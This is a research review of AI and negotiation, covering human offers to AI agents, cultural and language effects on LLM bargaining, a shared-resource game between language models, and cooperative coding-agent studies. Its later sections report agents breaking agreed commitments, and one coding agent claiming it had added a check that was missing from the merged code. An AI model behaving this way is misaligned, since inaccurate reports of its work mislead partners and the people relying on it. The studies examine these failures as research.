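The experiment was too small to show that disclosure has no effect on offers. The researchers estimated an increase of 0.3 points, but the margin of error runs from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of about 3.5, which is nearly the whole gap between offers to people and offers to the AI. The disclosure was also indirect. Participants read in the instructions that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, but had to infer that the AI they faced might earn money for somebody else. A plain statement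 might have had more effect.

The payment rule also changed people's own incentives. Their earnings counted only half the time, so generosity and refusal cost them less than in the other AI group. If anything, this should have led to more refusals, which makes the fall in refusals more impressive. It should also have encouraged higher offers, yet the average offer barely changed.

Godazgar and colleagues tested a related form of disclosure on 2,234 people. In their game, three players divided 12 points, and any two could make a deal that left out the third. Points lost value over time. Some groups heard that players labelled AI were independent agents, while others heard that people had delegated their decisions to an AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less per round than those labelled human. The gap was £0.160 when the AI supposedly acted alone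 and £0.148 when it supposedly acted for a person. This difference could easily be due to chance, although the experiment could not quite rule out a small benefit from mentioning the person.

Opening offers to the players labelled AI were lower under both descriptions, which agrees with the Osaka result. Players labelled AI were part of the final agreement in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for the others. This difference explained only 29 per cent of the earnings gap between the two groups, and smaller payments within agreements explained the rest. A remedy that makes people more willing to close a deal, but no more generous, would leave most of such a gap.

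Other experiments found that people may treat an AI badly even when they know it represents somebody. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) used an ultimatum game with 480 participants, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The responders chose whether to face a person, a person with an AI adviser, or an AI that made the proposal for a passive human player. Most chose a person, and they demanded more money to accept a deal with the AI. The great majority of responders whose own predictions implied that they would earn most with the AI still avoided it.

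Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) found results more favourable to disclosure in *Ultimatum bargaining*. They varied whether people faced a human or an algorithm, and whether the algorithm imitated people, maximised its gains or came without an explanation. People generally treated these opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, responders could choose whom to face, which may explain why they so strongly preferred people.

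In a laboratory, the beneficiary is usually another participant. Fu and colleagues mention that Walmart uses chatbots to negotiate with suppliers and that the clothing retailer ASOS has used one to haggle with customers. A supplier already knows that Walmart stands to gain, and may feel less sympathy for a large company than a student feels for another student. Disclosure could also hurt the person who receives it, because if it makes people reluctant to refuse, a firm could instruct its agent to offer less. The Osaka experiment could not test how much less people would accept, because the AI nearly always offered 40.

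How an agent behaves may matter as much as whom it benefits. In a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues, cited by Godazgar and colleagues, language-model agents overcame people's reluctance to cooperate with machines by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically. This suggests that an agent that gives away too much would not earn better treatment in return.

### Disagreement about unfair offers

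Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people punish machines more or less than they punish each other. In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues found that people playing an ultimatum game refused unequal offers from a person more often than those from a computer. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* points out that they also refused many of the computer's offers, even though no human partner would have benefited from the larger share.

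Fu and colleagues describe a repeated ultimatum game in which Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) found the opposite. People were more likely to refuse an offer from an AI when it put them at a disadvantage, but less likely to refuse one when it favoured them. They seem to have minded being behind a machine more, and being ahead of one less, than they did with a person.

Some of this conflict may come from the size of the offers. People might well refuse an insultingly low offer from a machine and still accept a slightly unequal one. The AI in Osaka offered 40 points out of 100 almost every time, so the experiment shows very little about how people respond to offers of 10 or 20. A refusal in Osaka also led to another stage, whereas in an ultimatum game it immediately leaves both players with nothing.

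People's beliefs about machines could push them in either direction. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports two studies in which participants judged AI to be guided by reason and people by emotion. In a further study from the same paper, participants made more economically rational decisions when they thought they were playing an ultimatum game against an AI. In that game, an economically rational responder accepts small offers, and a rational proposer offers no more than the other side is likely to accept. Offering so little can backfire against a model such as GPT-5.4 that refuses profitable offers.

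### When the parties can talk

The games described so far allow only numbers and a choice between accepting and refusing. In *Haggling with a bot*, Chen and Huang (2026) studied a fuller negotiation, in which people acting as retailers had to agree on a wholesale price and a quantity with language models acting as suppliers. According to Fu and colleagues, the results in most conditions resembled known results from negotiations between people.

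The exception was when the retailer bore the inventory risk (the risk of being left with unsold stock) and the parties could exchange only structured offers. In that case, the models obtained higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus.

A hypothetical order shows why talk might matter here. A retailer buys 100 coats at 60 each and hopes to sell them at 100. The retailer gains 4,000 if all the coats sell but loses 1,000 if only half do. In a written message, the retailer can explain that 60 is too high a price for whoever carries this risk, whereas a supplier who sees only a low price and a quantity may not infer the reason. Chen and Huang's result fits this explanation, but people may also have judged the risk poorly because they had no conversation to prompt them to think about it.

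In shopping scenarios studied by Shen and Jin (2024), consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had made the offer, because they thought its price was more accurate and better informed. The effect was stronger among people from poorer backgrounds. A shopper who treats a seller's opening price as an estimate of the item's value may not realise there is room to bargain.

People may trust an AI counterpart less than a human one before negotiations begin. Sondern, Arnholz and Hertel (2025) asked participants to imagine negotiating the terms of a job with an AI or with a person. Participants expected to trust the AI less and to feel less satisfied afterwards, and giving the AI an avatar did not remove the difference. However, nobody in the study negotiated, and such expectations can differ greatly from experience. The Osaka participants had expected bargaining with the AI to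 drag on, but about nine games in ten ended with the first offer.

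## Bargaining in different languages and cultures

Long before AI agents existed, people bargained with counterparts whose habits differed from their own. Researchers have measured how much this hurts negotiations by comparing pairs of negotiators from the same country with pairs from two countries. This resembles comparing AI agents in self-play and cross-play.

### American and Japanese negotiators

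Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, ran a simulated negotiation with 47 American pairs, 18 Japanese pairs and 30 mixed pairs. The mixed pairs had lower joint gains (total surplus) than either the American or the Japanese pairs. They understood less about each other's priorities and were less able to use what they did understand to increase joint gains.

Priorities matter whenever a deal covers several issues. Suppose a buyer and a supplier must settle a delivery date and a payment date. The buyer values getting its preferred delivery date at 40 and its preferred payment date at 10, and the supplier's values are reversed. Each gains 25 if they split the difference on both dates, but 40 if the buyer gets its delivery date and the supplier gets its payment date. Negotiators call this kind of trade logrolling, and they are unlikely to find it unless at least one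 side learns the other's priorities.

In their review *Culture and Negotiation*, Brett and Crotty (2007) describe two ways negotiators learn each other's priorities. In a direct exchange, the supplier asks whether the delivery date or the payment date matters more, and the buyer answers. In an indirect exchange, the buyer might propose delivery in one week and payment in 90 days, and then delivery in one week and payment in 60 days. The supplier infers that the buyer cares more about delivery, because the buyer gave ground only on payment. American pairs relied more on questions and answers, and Japanese pairs more on the pattern of offers. Negotiators from both cultures who used their own culture's method well achieved equally high joint gains.

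Adair, Okumura and Brett (2001), in *Negotiation behavior when cultures collide*, analysed transcripts of American and Japanese managers negotiating within and across cultures. In the mixed pairs, the Japanese managers adapted to the American style of direct exchange, but joint gains were lower than in same-culture pairs. According to Brett and Crotty, the American managers did not understand their counterparts' priorities and failed to get them to discuss how to conduct the negotiation.

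A larger study by Adair and Brett in 2005 included 45 mixed pairs, in which Americans negotiated with people from Japan or Hong Kong. These pairs also exchanged information directly but seemed unable to use it to make good offers. One possible reason comes from a comparison of 20 American and 20 Japanese pairs, in which early offers were associated with higher joint gains among the Japanese and lower joint gains among the Americans. The Japanese used early offers to gather information, whereas the researchers had expected early offers to act as anchors for the Americans. An American may therefore mistake a Japanese counterpart's early offer for a demand when it is meant more as a way to gather information.

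In a small study of Mexican and Norwegian negotiators, the Norwegian pairs did best and the mixed pairs did about as well as the Mexican ones, so mixed pairs do not always do worse than both groups. Some losses also have causes other than differing conventions. Imai and Gelfand (2010), in *The culturally intelligent negotiator*, point out that people cooperate less readily with outsiders and think less flexibly when anxious. Negotiators may also disagree about the goal. In an experiment that Brett and Crotty review, Americans took an instruction to cooperate to mean seeking the largest joint gain, while Hong Kong Chinese took it to mean seeking equality. Agents clash in the same way when one is utilitarian and the other egalitarian.

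Imai and Gelfand gave 124 American and East Asian negotiators a questionnaire on cultural intelligence, the ability to adapt to unfamiliar cultures, a week before they negotiated. Higher scores predicted more exchanges in which one useful disclosure or proposal led to another, and these exchanges predicted higher joint profit. Intelligence, emotional intelligence, personality and international experience did not account for the result. How well a pair exchanged information depended more on its lower-scoring member than on its higher-scoring one, so one adaptable negotiator could not fully make up for a less adaptable partner. This may be why the Japanese managers' efforts to adapt were not enough.

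### Three games in four languages

A language model learns each language from different texts, so its bargaining may change with the language it uses. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Language of Bargaining* with 4,320 games among four older models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every game paired two different models. Some received no instruction about language and played in English. The others were told to speak and bargain only in Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi.

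In the ultimatum game, the models divided a pool of 100 units.

| Language | Average first offer | Proposals accepted | Proposer's average payoff | Responder's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% | 62.1 | 36.3 |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% | 59.4 | 37.0 |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% | 58.6 | 35.3 |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% | 63.3 | 33.4 |

First offers in Punjabi were significantly lower than in any other language. The models accepted significantly fewer proposals in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, but neither player's average payoff in any other language differed significantly from the English figure. The two players' average payoffs add up to about 98 in English and between 94 and 97 in the other languages.

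The English games had no language instruction, so the instruction may explain some of the differences between the English games and the others, but it cannot explain why offers were lower in Punjabi than in Hindi or Gujarati. Punjabi offers also remained the lowest when Sinha and colleagues reworded the instruction or wrote it in the language of the game.

When the models negotiated a sale, the division of the surplus barely changed between languages. They reached a deal in at least 97 per cent of games in every language. Out of a surplus of 20, sellers received an average of 7.1 in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the other languages, a difference that could be due to chance.

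In the third game, each model held two resources and could trade them. The models exchanged about 16 units in English and between 18 and 19 in the other languages. Sinha and colleagues interpret this as a richer exploration of cooperative deals. However, their scoring counted all resources equally, and the two players' average payoffs add up to 60 in every language, so the extra trading produced no extra surplus.

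### Headstrong buyers in English and Korean

Firms often tell an agent how to behave as well as what to achieve. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, tested whether instructions about behavior have the same effect in different languages. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiated in either English or Korean over 12 items from American classified advertisements. Some buyers had instructions to be cooperative and concede readily, others had instructions to be headstrong and concede slowly, and the rest had no instructions of either kind. Half of the sellers urgently needed cash. The table shows how often the 430 usable negotiations ended in a deal.

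| Buyer's instruction | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |
| All buyers | 52.5% | 77.3% |

Telling the buyer to be headstrong lowered the agreement rate by 14 percentage points in Korean but raised it by 9 in English. A firm that tested this instruction only in English would have misjudged its effect in Korean.

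Buyers opened at almost the same prices in English and Korean, but Korean-speaking sellers then conceded more. If the buyer's target was $100 and the seller's was $200, the average deal would be about $151 in English and $126 in Korean. These averages cover different sets of deals, though, because many negotiations that succeeded in Korean failed in English.

The English results depend heavily on one kind of failure. When buyers had no special instruction and sellers were in no hurry, they reached a deal only 11 per cent of the time. In 28 of the 32 failures, the buyer left after treating its target price as a hard limit, in effect confusing it with its reservation price. Eom and Khandwekar therefore caution that the size of the language gap is specific to their prompt and model. In a repeat with Qwen3.7 Flash, the overall gap shrank from 25 percentage points to 14, with a margin of error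 that extended down to zero.

Another model labelled the tone of the messages. Its labels showed that Korean-speaking sellers softened refusals and counteroffers more often than English-speaking ones. Eom and Khandwekar do not claim that politeness caused the extra deals. They had also translated the buyers' and sellers' instructions, so the Korean wording of "headstrong" may have been milder than the English.

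Both experiments compared only pairs who shared a language. They show that a model's bargaining habits can change with the language, but not what happens when negotiators with different habits meet. Roth and Schoumaker's experiment has the same limit, since it never paired people trained to expect different divisions. Eom and Khandwekar recommend pairing a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller, and the reverse. This would test for misunderstanding and show whether the buyer's or the seller's language makes the difference.

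### A third model that rewrites messages

*Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues* (Hua, Qu and Haffari, 2024) describes an early attempt at a remedy, in which a third model rewrote messages that broke social norms. Copies of GPT-3.5 negotiated in Chinese over products, houses and salaries. The seller or job seeker broke norms in about 44 per cent of turns, for instance by using aggressive language.

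The best version of this model worked from eight examples of earlier rewrites. To choose them, the researchers simulated negotiations with and without each example and compared the results using this score:

R = 0.7 × price + 0.1 × deal + 0.1 × trust + 0.1 × relationship

The price ranges from 0 to 1. The deal term is 1 for an agreement and −1 for an impasse, while trust and relationship are each 1 if they improved, 0 if they stayed the same and −1 if they got worse. An example's value is the average increase in R when the third model uses it. The researchers then searched for the combination of examples that raised the score most.

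| Messages | Product deals | House deals | Salary deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm violations | 90% | 78% | 90% |
| Violations, not rewritten | 74% | 60% | 80% |
| Violations, rewritten from instructions alone | 76% | 66% | 84% |
| Violations, rewritten with selected examples | 82% | 76% | 90% |

On average across the three topics, violations reduced the agreement rate from 86 to 71 per cent. Rewriting with selected examples brought it back up to 83 per cent, while rewriting from instructions alone raised it only to 75. Each figure in the table comes from 100 simulated negotiations, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

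Most of the score R depends on a high price, which benefits the seller. The third model therefore assisted the side that caused offence, and a buyer could not rely on it as a neutral mediator. It also did not have to detect the violations, because the simulation had already marked them. A remark that offends people in one culture but not in another is harder to recognise than open aggression.

A rewrite must also preserve what the message means for the negotiation. If a seller writes "take it or leave it" and the model turns this into a friendly request, the buyer may keep haggling and lose the deal. Brett's *Negotiating Globally* gives an example of rephrasing a complaint without losing its content. An American manager found that bicycles made for him in China rattled. Rejecting them outright would have been extremely rude there, so he visited the factory, rode a few, and asked whether the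 rattle was normal and whether his German customer would think something was wrong. The bicycles in the next shipment did not rattle.

Hua and colleagues also let members of their own team choose between their original sentences and the rewrites. They report that people preferred the rewrites but give no figures. If the sender could choose, each side would at least know which words had reached the other.

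### Agreement between agents with different values

Polite wording cannot settle a disagreement about what matters. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained eight agents, each representing one country, on answers to the World Values Survey and had pairs of them discuss contentious social questions.

In their procedure, each agent begins with a few principles and gives them equal weight. The program then calculates equilibrium weights for both agents. Next, each agent proposes new principles and keeps the one that scores best against the other's current mix. These steps repeat until neither agent can find a better addition. The score has three parts:

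U = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency measures how closely a proposal resembles the agent's original position, and acceptance measures how closely it resembles the other side's current principles. Novelty penalises repetition. In one case, two agents with different priorities both came to give the most weight to respect for national sovereignty (0.62 and 0.61) and kept human rights as a secondary principle.

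Zhang and colleagues compared this new procedure with a plain debate, in which the agents exchange arguments until each endorses the other's position. In debates between the American and Thai agents, the outcome drifted towards the American position, which the researchers attribute to the Western bias of the models' original training. When each agent instead revised its own answer with the other culture in mind, both stayed close to their starting positions. The new procedure usually ended nearer the middle.

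An agent's drift away from the views it is meant to represent can mislead anyone who judges a negotiation by whether the agents agree. A Thai principal would think the debate had succeeded, even though the agent had stopped representing Thai views.

Across seven pairs of countries, the new procedure scored 84 per cent on a measure of acceptance, compared with 39 and 41 per cent for the two alternatives. Agents also kept slightly more of their original values, at 56 per cent compared with 50. The acceptance measure is based on how well each agent's model predicts the other's text. The procedure rewards proposals for resembling the other side's, so it should have some advantage on this measure. The researchers did not ask people from these countries whether they would accept the results, and the agents had no money or contract to lose if they failed to agree.

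### Stereotypes and actual bargaining habits

A model told to bargain in Korean, or to represent Thailand, may produce a stereotype of how Koreans or Thais negotiate. Eom and Khandwekar warn against using their results to stereotype people. Their Korean negotiations were translations of American ones, with dollar prices and American locations.

Zhang and colleagues took more care to represent real opinions. If 30 per cent of a country's respondents chose an answer, about 30 per cent of the training examples for that question expressed it. This preserves some of the disagreement within a country, but the survey records people's values rather than how they negotiate. Brett and Crotty report that an individual's cultural values do not predict behaviour well. *Culture and negotiation strategy*, by Adair, Brett and colleagues, measured five values and norms among negotiators from six cultures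 and found that only the norm for sharing information was directly related to joint gains.

Cultural averages can also mislead a negotiator about an individual. Brett points out that habits vary within cultures and overlap between them, so some people negotiate more like a typical member of another culture than of their own. Brett and Crotty add that Chinese managers who choose to work for multinational companies may be much less collectivist than the national average. An agent that used early offers to gather information from every Japanese customer could cause the misunderstanding this approach was meant to prevent.

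Researchers could check the models against the human studies by testing whether early offers raise joint gains when models negotiate in Japanese and lower them in English, as they did among people. Sinha and colleagues, Eom and Khandwekar, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare their agents with human negotiators.

The objection limits what these experiments can show about people, but a language effect can matter to a principal even if it reflects a stereotype. A seller whose agent concedes more in Korean than in English may get a lower price, whether or not Korean sellers bargain that way.

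## Two language models dividing shared resources

Two language models may settle for a poor deal because they cannot work out a better one, because each lacks information that the other has, or because the negotiation itself goes wrong. The experiments on language and culture did not separate these causes. Yao and colleagues built a game whose best outcome a computer can calculate, which let them examine each cause in turn.

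### Buying from a common pool

Two agents buy materials from the same pool. In one version, the pool contains 10 units of wood at $1 each, 10 of stone at $1.50 and 6 of gold at $3. Each agent can spend up to $18 on at most two materials, and unspent money is worth nothing.

Each agent also has three private projects. A project needs certain materials and earns a fixed number of points every time the agent completes it. In one game, the first agent's best project earned 9 points for every 3 stone, while its partner's earned 9 points for every 3 stone and 1 wood.

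Each agent can first send the other up to five messages. They may describe their projects, propose a division or bluff, and the messages are not binding. Each then submits its purchases without seeing the other's. If their combined order for any material exceeds the supply, which Yao and colleagues call an overdraw, both earn nothing in that round. Otherwise both get what they ordered. They then see each other's purchases but not points. A game has four rounds, each with a full pool and a new budget.

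The agents also write reasoning that their partners cannot see, which let the researchers compare an agent's plans with what it told its partner.

An agent can explain its requests by describing its project. If it asks for 6 stone without giving a reason, its partner can't tell whether 4 would be enough, or whether wood would work as well. Suppose a pool holds 6 wood and 6 stone. Agent A earns 10 points for every 2 wood, and agent B earns 10 points for every 2 stone. If they split each material equally, each gets 3 wood and 3 stone and can complete its project once, for 20 points in total. If A takes all the wood and B takes all the stone, each can complete its project three times, for 60 points in total.

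### Measuring how far the agents' goals conflict

Yao and colleagues describe the conflict between two agents with a compatibility ratio:

Compatibility ratio = M / (V₁ + V₂)

M is the most that the agents can earn together, and V₁ and V₂ are the most that each could earn with the pool to itself. In the invented game, each could earn 30 alone and they could earn 60 together, so the ratio is 1. If B's project also needed wood, each could still earn 30 alone, but they could earn only 30 together, so the ratio would be 0.5. The researchers used ratios of about 0.5 (strong conflict), 0.8 (moderate conflict) and 1 (no conflict). The agents did not know which kind of game they were playing.

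Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played in every possible pairing, including with copies of themselves. The projects stayed the same throughout half of the games and changed every round in the other half. In half of the games, the researchers also erased one agent's memory between rounds and told the agents that they faced a different opponent each time. The researchers ran ten games for each combination, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

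The main measure is efficiency, which is the two agents' combined points divided by the highest combined total possible. A round is optimal if the agents reach that total.

### Solving alone, playing in silence and seeing everything

Before the games, Yao and colleagues gave each model both agents' projects and asked it to find the best division by itself. They kept only the games that all three models solved on the first attempt. The models could therefore calculate the answer, although they might do so less reliably in the middle of a conversation.

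The researchers then had copies of each model play without exchanging messages.

| Conflict | Efficiency without messages | Efficiency with messages | Overdrawn rounds without messages | Overdrawn rounds with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

Messages helped a great deal, so the models could use conversation even though some losses remained. Messages helped even without conflict, because the agents still had to choose compatible plans when several were good.

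In another 120 games, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each received a full description of the other's projects before talking. Yao and colleagues say they chose this pair because it was the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict, but in their results Qwen and Sonnet did worse.

| Measure | Private projects | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Overdrawn rounds | 12.3% | 8.1% |
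| Optimal rounds | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Poor allocations repeated in the next round | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Full information prevented some overdraws, which raised the average score. It did not reliably help the agents find the best division, and they became twice as likely to repeat a poor one. Yao and colleagues suggest that the agents agreed on a plan early and then saw no reason to discuss it again. Hidden information therefore accounts for only part of the loss.

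Full information did almost eliminate incompatible beliefs about the task. In one game with private projects, each agent had a project called "project_c". One agent wrote that project_c needed 2 stone, and the other replied that it needed 5 gold. Each was reading its own instructions correctly, but neither realised that they were describing different projects. The researchers used a language model to label every round for problems of this kind. It flagged incompatible beliefs in 37.5 per cent of this pair's rounds with private projects and in 1.0 per cent with full information. Some of this confusion arose because the experiment gave both agents' projects the same names.

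These labels are approximate. People also labelled 40 of the rounds, and the researchers measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.53 for incompatible beliefs and ranged from 0.30 to 0.70 across the five main labels.

### A best total that leaves one agent with almost nothing

Agents can miss the highest total without misunderstanding each other. In the game where both agents' best projects needed stone, the most they could earn together was 29 points, with 27 going to one agent and 2 to the other. If they divided the stone 6 to 4, they could earn 18 and 9, a total of 27. This division counts as suboptimal, but it is Pareto-optimal within a single round. The agents were instructed to maximise their own points, so each had good reason to refuse a division that would leave it with 2.

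The two agents could have shared the higher total by taking turns getting more points. But in games where the projects stayed the same, the agent with more points changed from one round to the next only 16.3 per cent of the time, and it changed every round in only 2.2 per cent of games. Agents can also fail to cooperate even when they understand each other well. *CollabSim* (2026) describes an investment game in which language-model agents confirmed to each other that they were all choosing safe individual returns over the group's investment.

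Overdraws are clearer failures, because both agents get nothing when many other divisions would have given them both something. They occurred in 15.7 per cent of all rounds and in 24.7 per cent of rounds with strong conflict. In games without conflict, both agents could earn their individual maximum at once, so neither had anything to gain from a worse division, yet they still missed the best total in about 29 per cent of those rounds. In 81.7 per cent of games, however, the agents had at least one optimal round.

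### Losing a shared history

Two agents that negotiate repeatedly can use what they learned in earlier rounds. Erasing one agent's memory reduced the share of optimal rounds from about 67 to 61 per cent for pairs of GPT-5 mini, and from about 44 to 36 per cent for pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not benefit from a stable partner. About 51 per cent of its pairs' rounds were optimal with their memories intact, and 56 per cent without. Yao and colleagues connect this to the length of its conversations. Sonnet used all five messages more often than the other two models, which often submitted their purchases early, and this gave it more opportunity to learn what an unfamiliar partner needed.

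Shared history could also do harm. In games without conflict, 38 per cent of rounds between Qwen models were optimal when partners stayed the same, compared with 50 per cent when partners changed. Stable Qwen pairs that had settled on a poor allocation they could have improved repeated it in 31 of 51 cases, while pairs that lost their shared history repeated it in 5 of 24.

### Keeping the first workable plan

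The agents nearly always corrected an obvious failure. After an overdraw, they repeated the same purchases only 0.6 per cent of the time. But they often kept a plan that had earned them some points, even when a better one was available. In games where the projects stayed the same, they repeated 29.2 per cent of the allocations that were poor but not overdrawn.

The agents repeated poor allocations most often in games where they had no conflict, at 46.0 per cent compared with 28.3 per cent under strong conflict. In the invented game with 6 wood and 6 stone, two agents that halved everything would each earn 10 points in every round. Unless they discussed their projects, they could not tell from the results that they could each have earned 30.

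The agents could settle on an early proposal before they knew enough to judge it. In 12.9 per cent of rounds, one agent told the other how much of a material to take, typically in the first message. Sonnet accepted 44 per cent of these proposals, Qwen 32 per cent and GPT-5 mini 21 per cent.

It is less clear how much accepting each other's proposals hurt the models' results. When the projects stayed the same, proposals that the partner followed exactly led to optimal and suboptimal rounds about equally often. When the projects changed every round, such proposals led to suboptimal rounds more often than optimal ones (20.9 per cent against 14.4 per cent). Accepting a reasonable first suggestion also saves effort, so the models' mistake was mainly that they accepted before asking what each side needed.

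### Equal amounts of unequal value

Both agents bought the same quantity of a shared material in 12.5 per cent of rounds. Nearly half of these equal splits were suboptimal, but they made up only 6.1 per cent of all rounds and were a minor source of loss compared with overdraws.

In one game, the first agent proposed taking 6 of the 10 stone and leaving 4. Its partner asked for 6 instead, explaining that this would let it complete a project twice for 18 points. The first agent suggested 5 each, and the partner accepted, although 5 was too little to complete that project twice. The agents avoided an overdraw but did not compare what each division would earn.

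Equal quantities seldom meant equal points, because the agents needed different materials. In the invented game, both agents get 30 points if they specialise, but only 10 if they halve everything. People trading coloured chips had also tended to exchange equal numbers, because they could not see what the chips were worth to each other. When Yao and colleagues let the agents see each other's projects, poor equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds. This suggests that the agents had split resources equally because they lacked information rather than because they were strongly attached to fairness.

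### Agreeing and then buying something else

Some pairs agreed on exact quantities and still ordered more than the pool held. In one game, an agent proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood, which left 8 stone and 2 wood for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini accepted, repeated its quantities and submitted its order. The first agent then calculated its order from scratch and found that 10 wood would let it complete a project twice. In its private reasoning, it allowed for the stone that GPT-5 mini would probably buy, but not for the 2 wood it had just offered that agent. It ordered all 10 wood, and both agents got nothing instead of 9 points each.

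In another game, Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed taking 6 stone and some gold and leaving 4 stone and the wood for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet repeated both sides' quantities, checked that the stone added up to 10, and submitted its order. Qwen then noticed that 10 stone would earn it 27 points. It announced that it would take all 10, which left no stone for Sonnet, but still told Sonnet to concentrate on wood and the remaining stone. Neither model earned any points in the game.

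People in conversation repeat exact terms as a strict check on understanding, and both agents had done so here. This established what they had agreed, but Qwen, which had made the proposal, did not apply the agreement when it placed its order. Self-interest does not explain this well, because once Sonnet had ordered 4 stone, Qwen could only lose by ordering more than 6.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the models fail to connect the quantities in a conversation to the decision that follows it. They infer this from the transcripts and did not examine the models' internal workings.

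The labelling model marked a broken commitment in 17.1 per cent of all rounds and 41.7 per cent of overdrawn ones. Its labels agreed fairly well with people's (kappa 0.63). But the definition was broad and included statements such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" as well as firm promises. Some agents may also have misled their partners deliberately, since the instructions allowed bluffing. With full information, the rate for GPT-5 mini and Qwen barely changed, from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent, so knowing a partner's needs evidently did not make these agents keep their commitments.

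### Different models did better together

Agents that fail because they have learned different conventions should do best with copies of themselves. The agents that Stastny and colleagues trained did, and so did DORA in seven-player Diplomacy. In the resource game, however, mixed pairs did better than pairs of copies under strong conflict.

| Pair | Efficiency, strong conflict | Overdrawn rounds, strong conflict | Optimal rounds, strong conflict | Efficiency, no conflict |
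|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 mini | 68.2% | 22.7% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Two Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 91.1% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 56.8% | 38.8% | 32.5% | 76.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 10.6% | 34.4% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 16.9% | 31.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 29.4% | 21.9% | 85.1% |

Under strong conflict, Sonnet and GPT-5 mini were more efficient together than either was with a copy of itself. The same was true of GPT-5 mini and Qwen, but Qwen and Sonnet only matched two copies of Sonnet. The gains came from avoiding overdraws. Two copies of GPT-5 mini had more optimal rounds under strong conflict than any mixed pair. Without conflict, the weaker model tended to lower the pair's performance, and GPT-5 mini did worse with Qwen than with a copy of itself.

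This result is evidence against the idea that clashing conventions explain every failure between separately trained agents. However, DORA and its copies had practised their game together, whereas Yao and colleagues did not train the language models on theirs. Two copies of the same language model therefore had no convention for this game that a different model would lack.

Copies may also reason too much alike. The agents must often buy different things to avoid an overdraw, but if two copies both identify stone as the best purchase, both will order it. Yao and colleagues similarly suggest that variety between the agents helps when their goals conflict, but they did not test this explanation.

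### More turns with a shared goal

Conflicting goals make it hard to tell poor communication from hard bargaining. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) removed the conflict by giving pairs of models tasks in which they succeed or fail together. In one task, a player describes a photograph and their partner has to find it among six. In another, each player has a list of people, and they must find the one person on both lists.

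Each player could write up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), divided over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Extra turns should never hurt, because the players can spread a two-turn conversation over 16 turns, and should often help, because the players can ask about whatever is still unclear.

With few exceptions, the models did no better with more turns, and on the picture tasks they did worse. They tended to stop too soon. On the photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when allowed sixteen. The models improved with more turns when searching the lists, but mostly by guessing one person after another. With sixteen turns, only Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning beat a program that guessed at random.

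One of these conversations contains a misunderstanding that people would notice. When a player was asked whether it knew anyone with the star sign Leo, it said it knew two, one of whom worked at Tesla. It then asked, "Do you know an Ethan who works at Tesla and likes Miles Davis?" A listener would naturally conclude that Ethan was the Leo at Tesla, but his sign was Cancer. The player had changed the subject without warning.

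Eisenstein and colleagues also checked whether the models were too agreeable. In a task about chess positions, the models accepted correct suggestions far more often than incorrect ones. Their willingness to accept early proposals in the resource game may therefore depend on the task. A player can check a claim about a chess position against its own board, but a division of stone may look acceptable until the player knows what its partner needs.

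### Pairs of coding agents

Programmers who share a project also have to divide work, make promises and rely on them. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add its own feature to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time, but could not see each other's code. The researchers then merged the copies and tested both features.

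Pairs of GPT-5 and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent given both features. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Messages made the agents less likely to edit the same lines but did not significantly improve their success. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit without discussing what values their code should use, and the combined program failed. Messages may be most useful for deciding who takes what, which would explain the contrast with the resource game. That decision is most of the task in the resource game, but in programming the pieces must also work together.

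Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. They attributed 42 per cent to agents that ignored what their partners had clearly told them, 32 per cent to broken commitments, and 26 per cent to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so. Its partner relied on the report, but the check was missing from the merged code.

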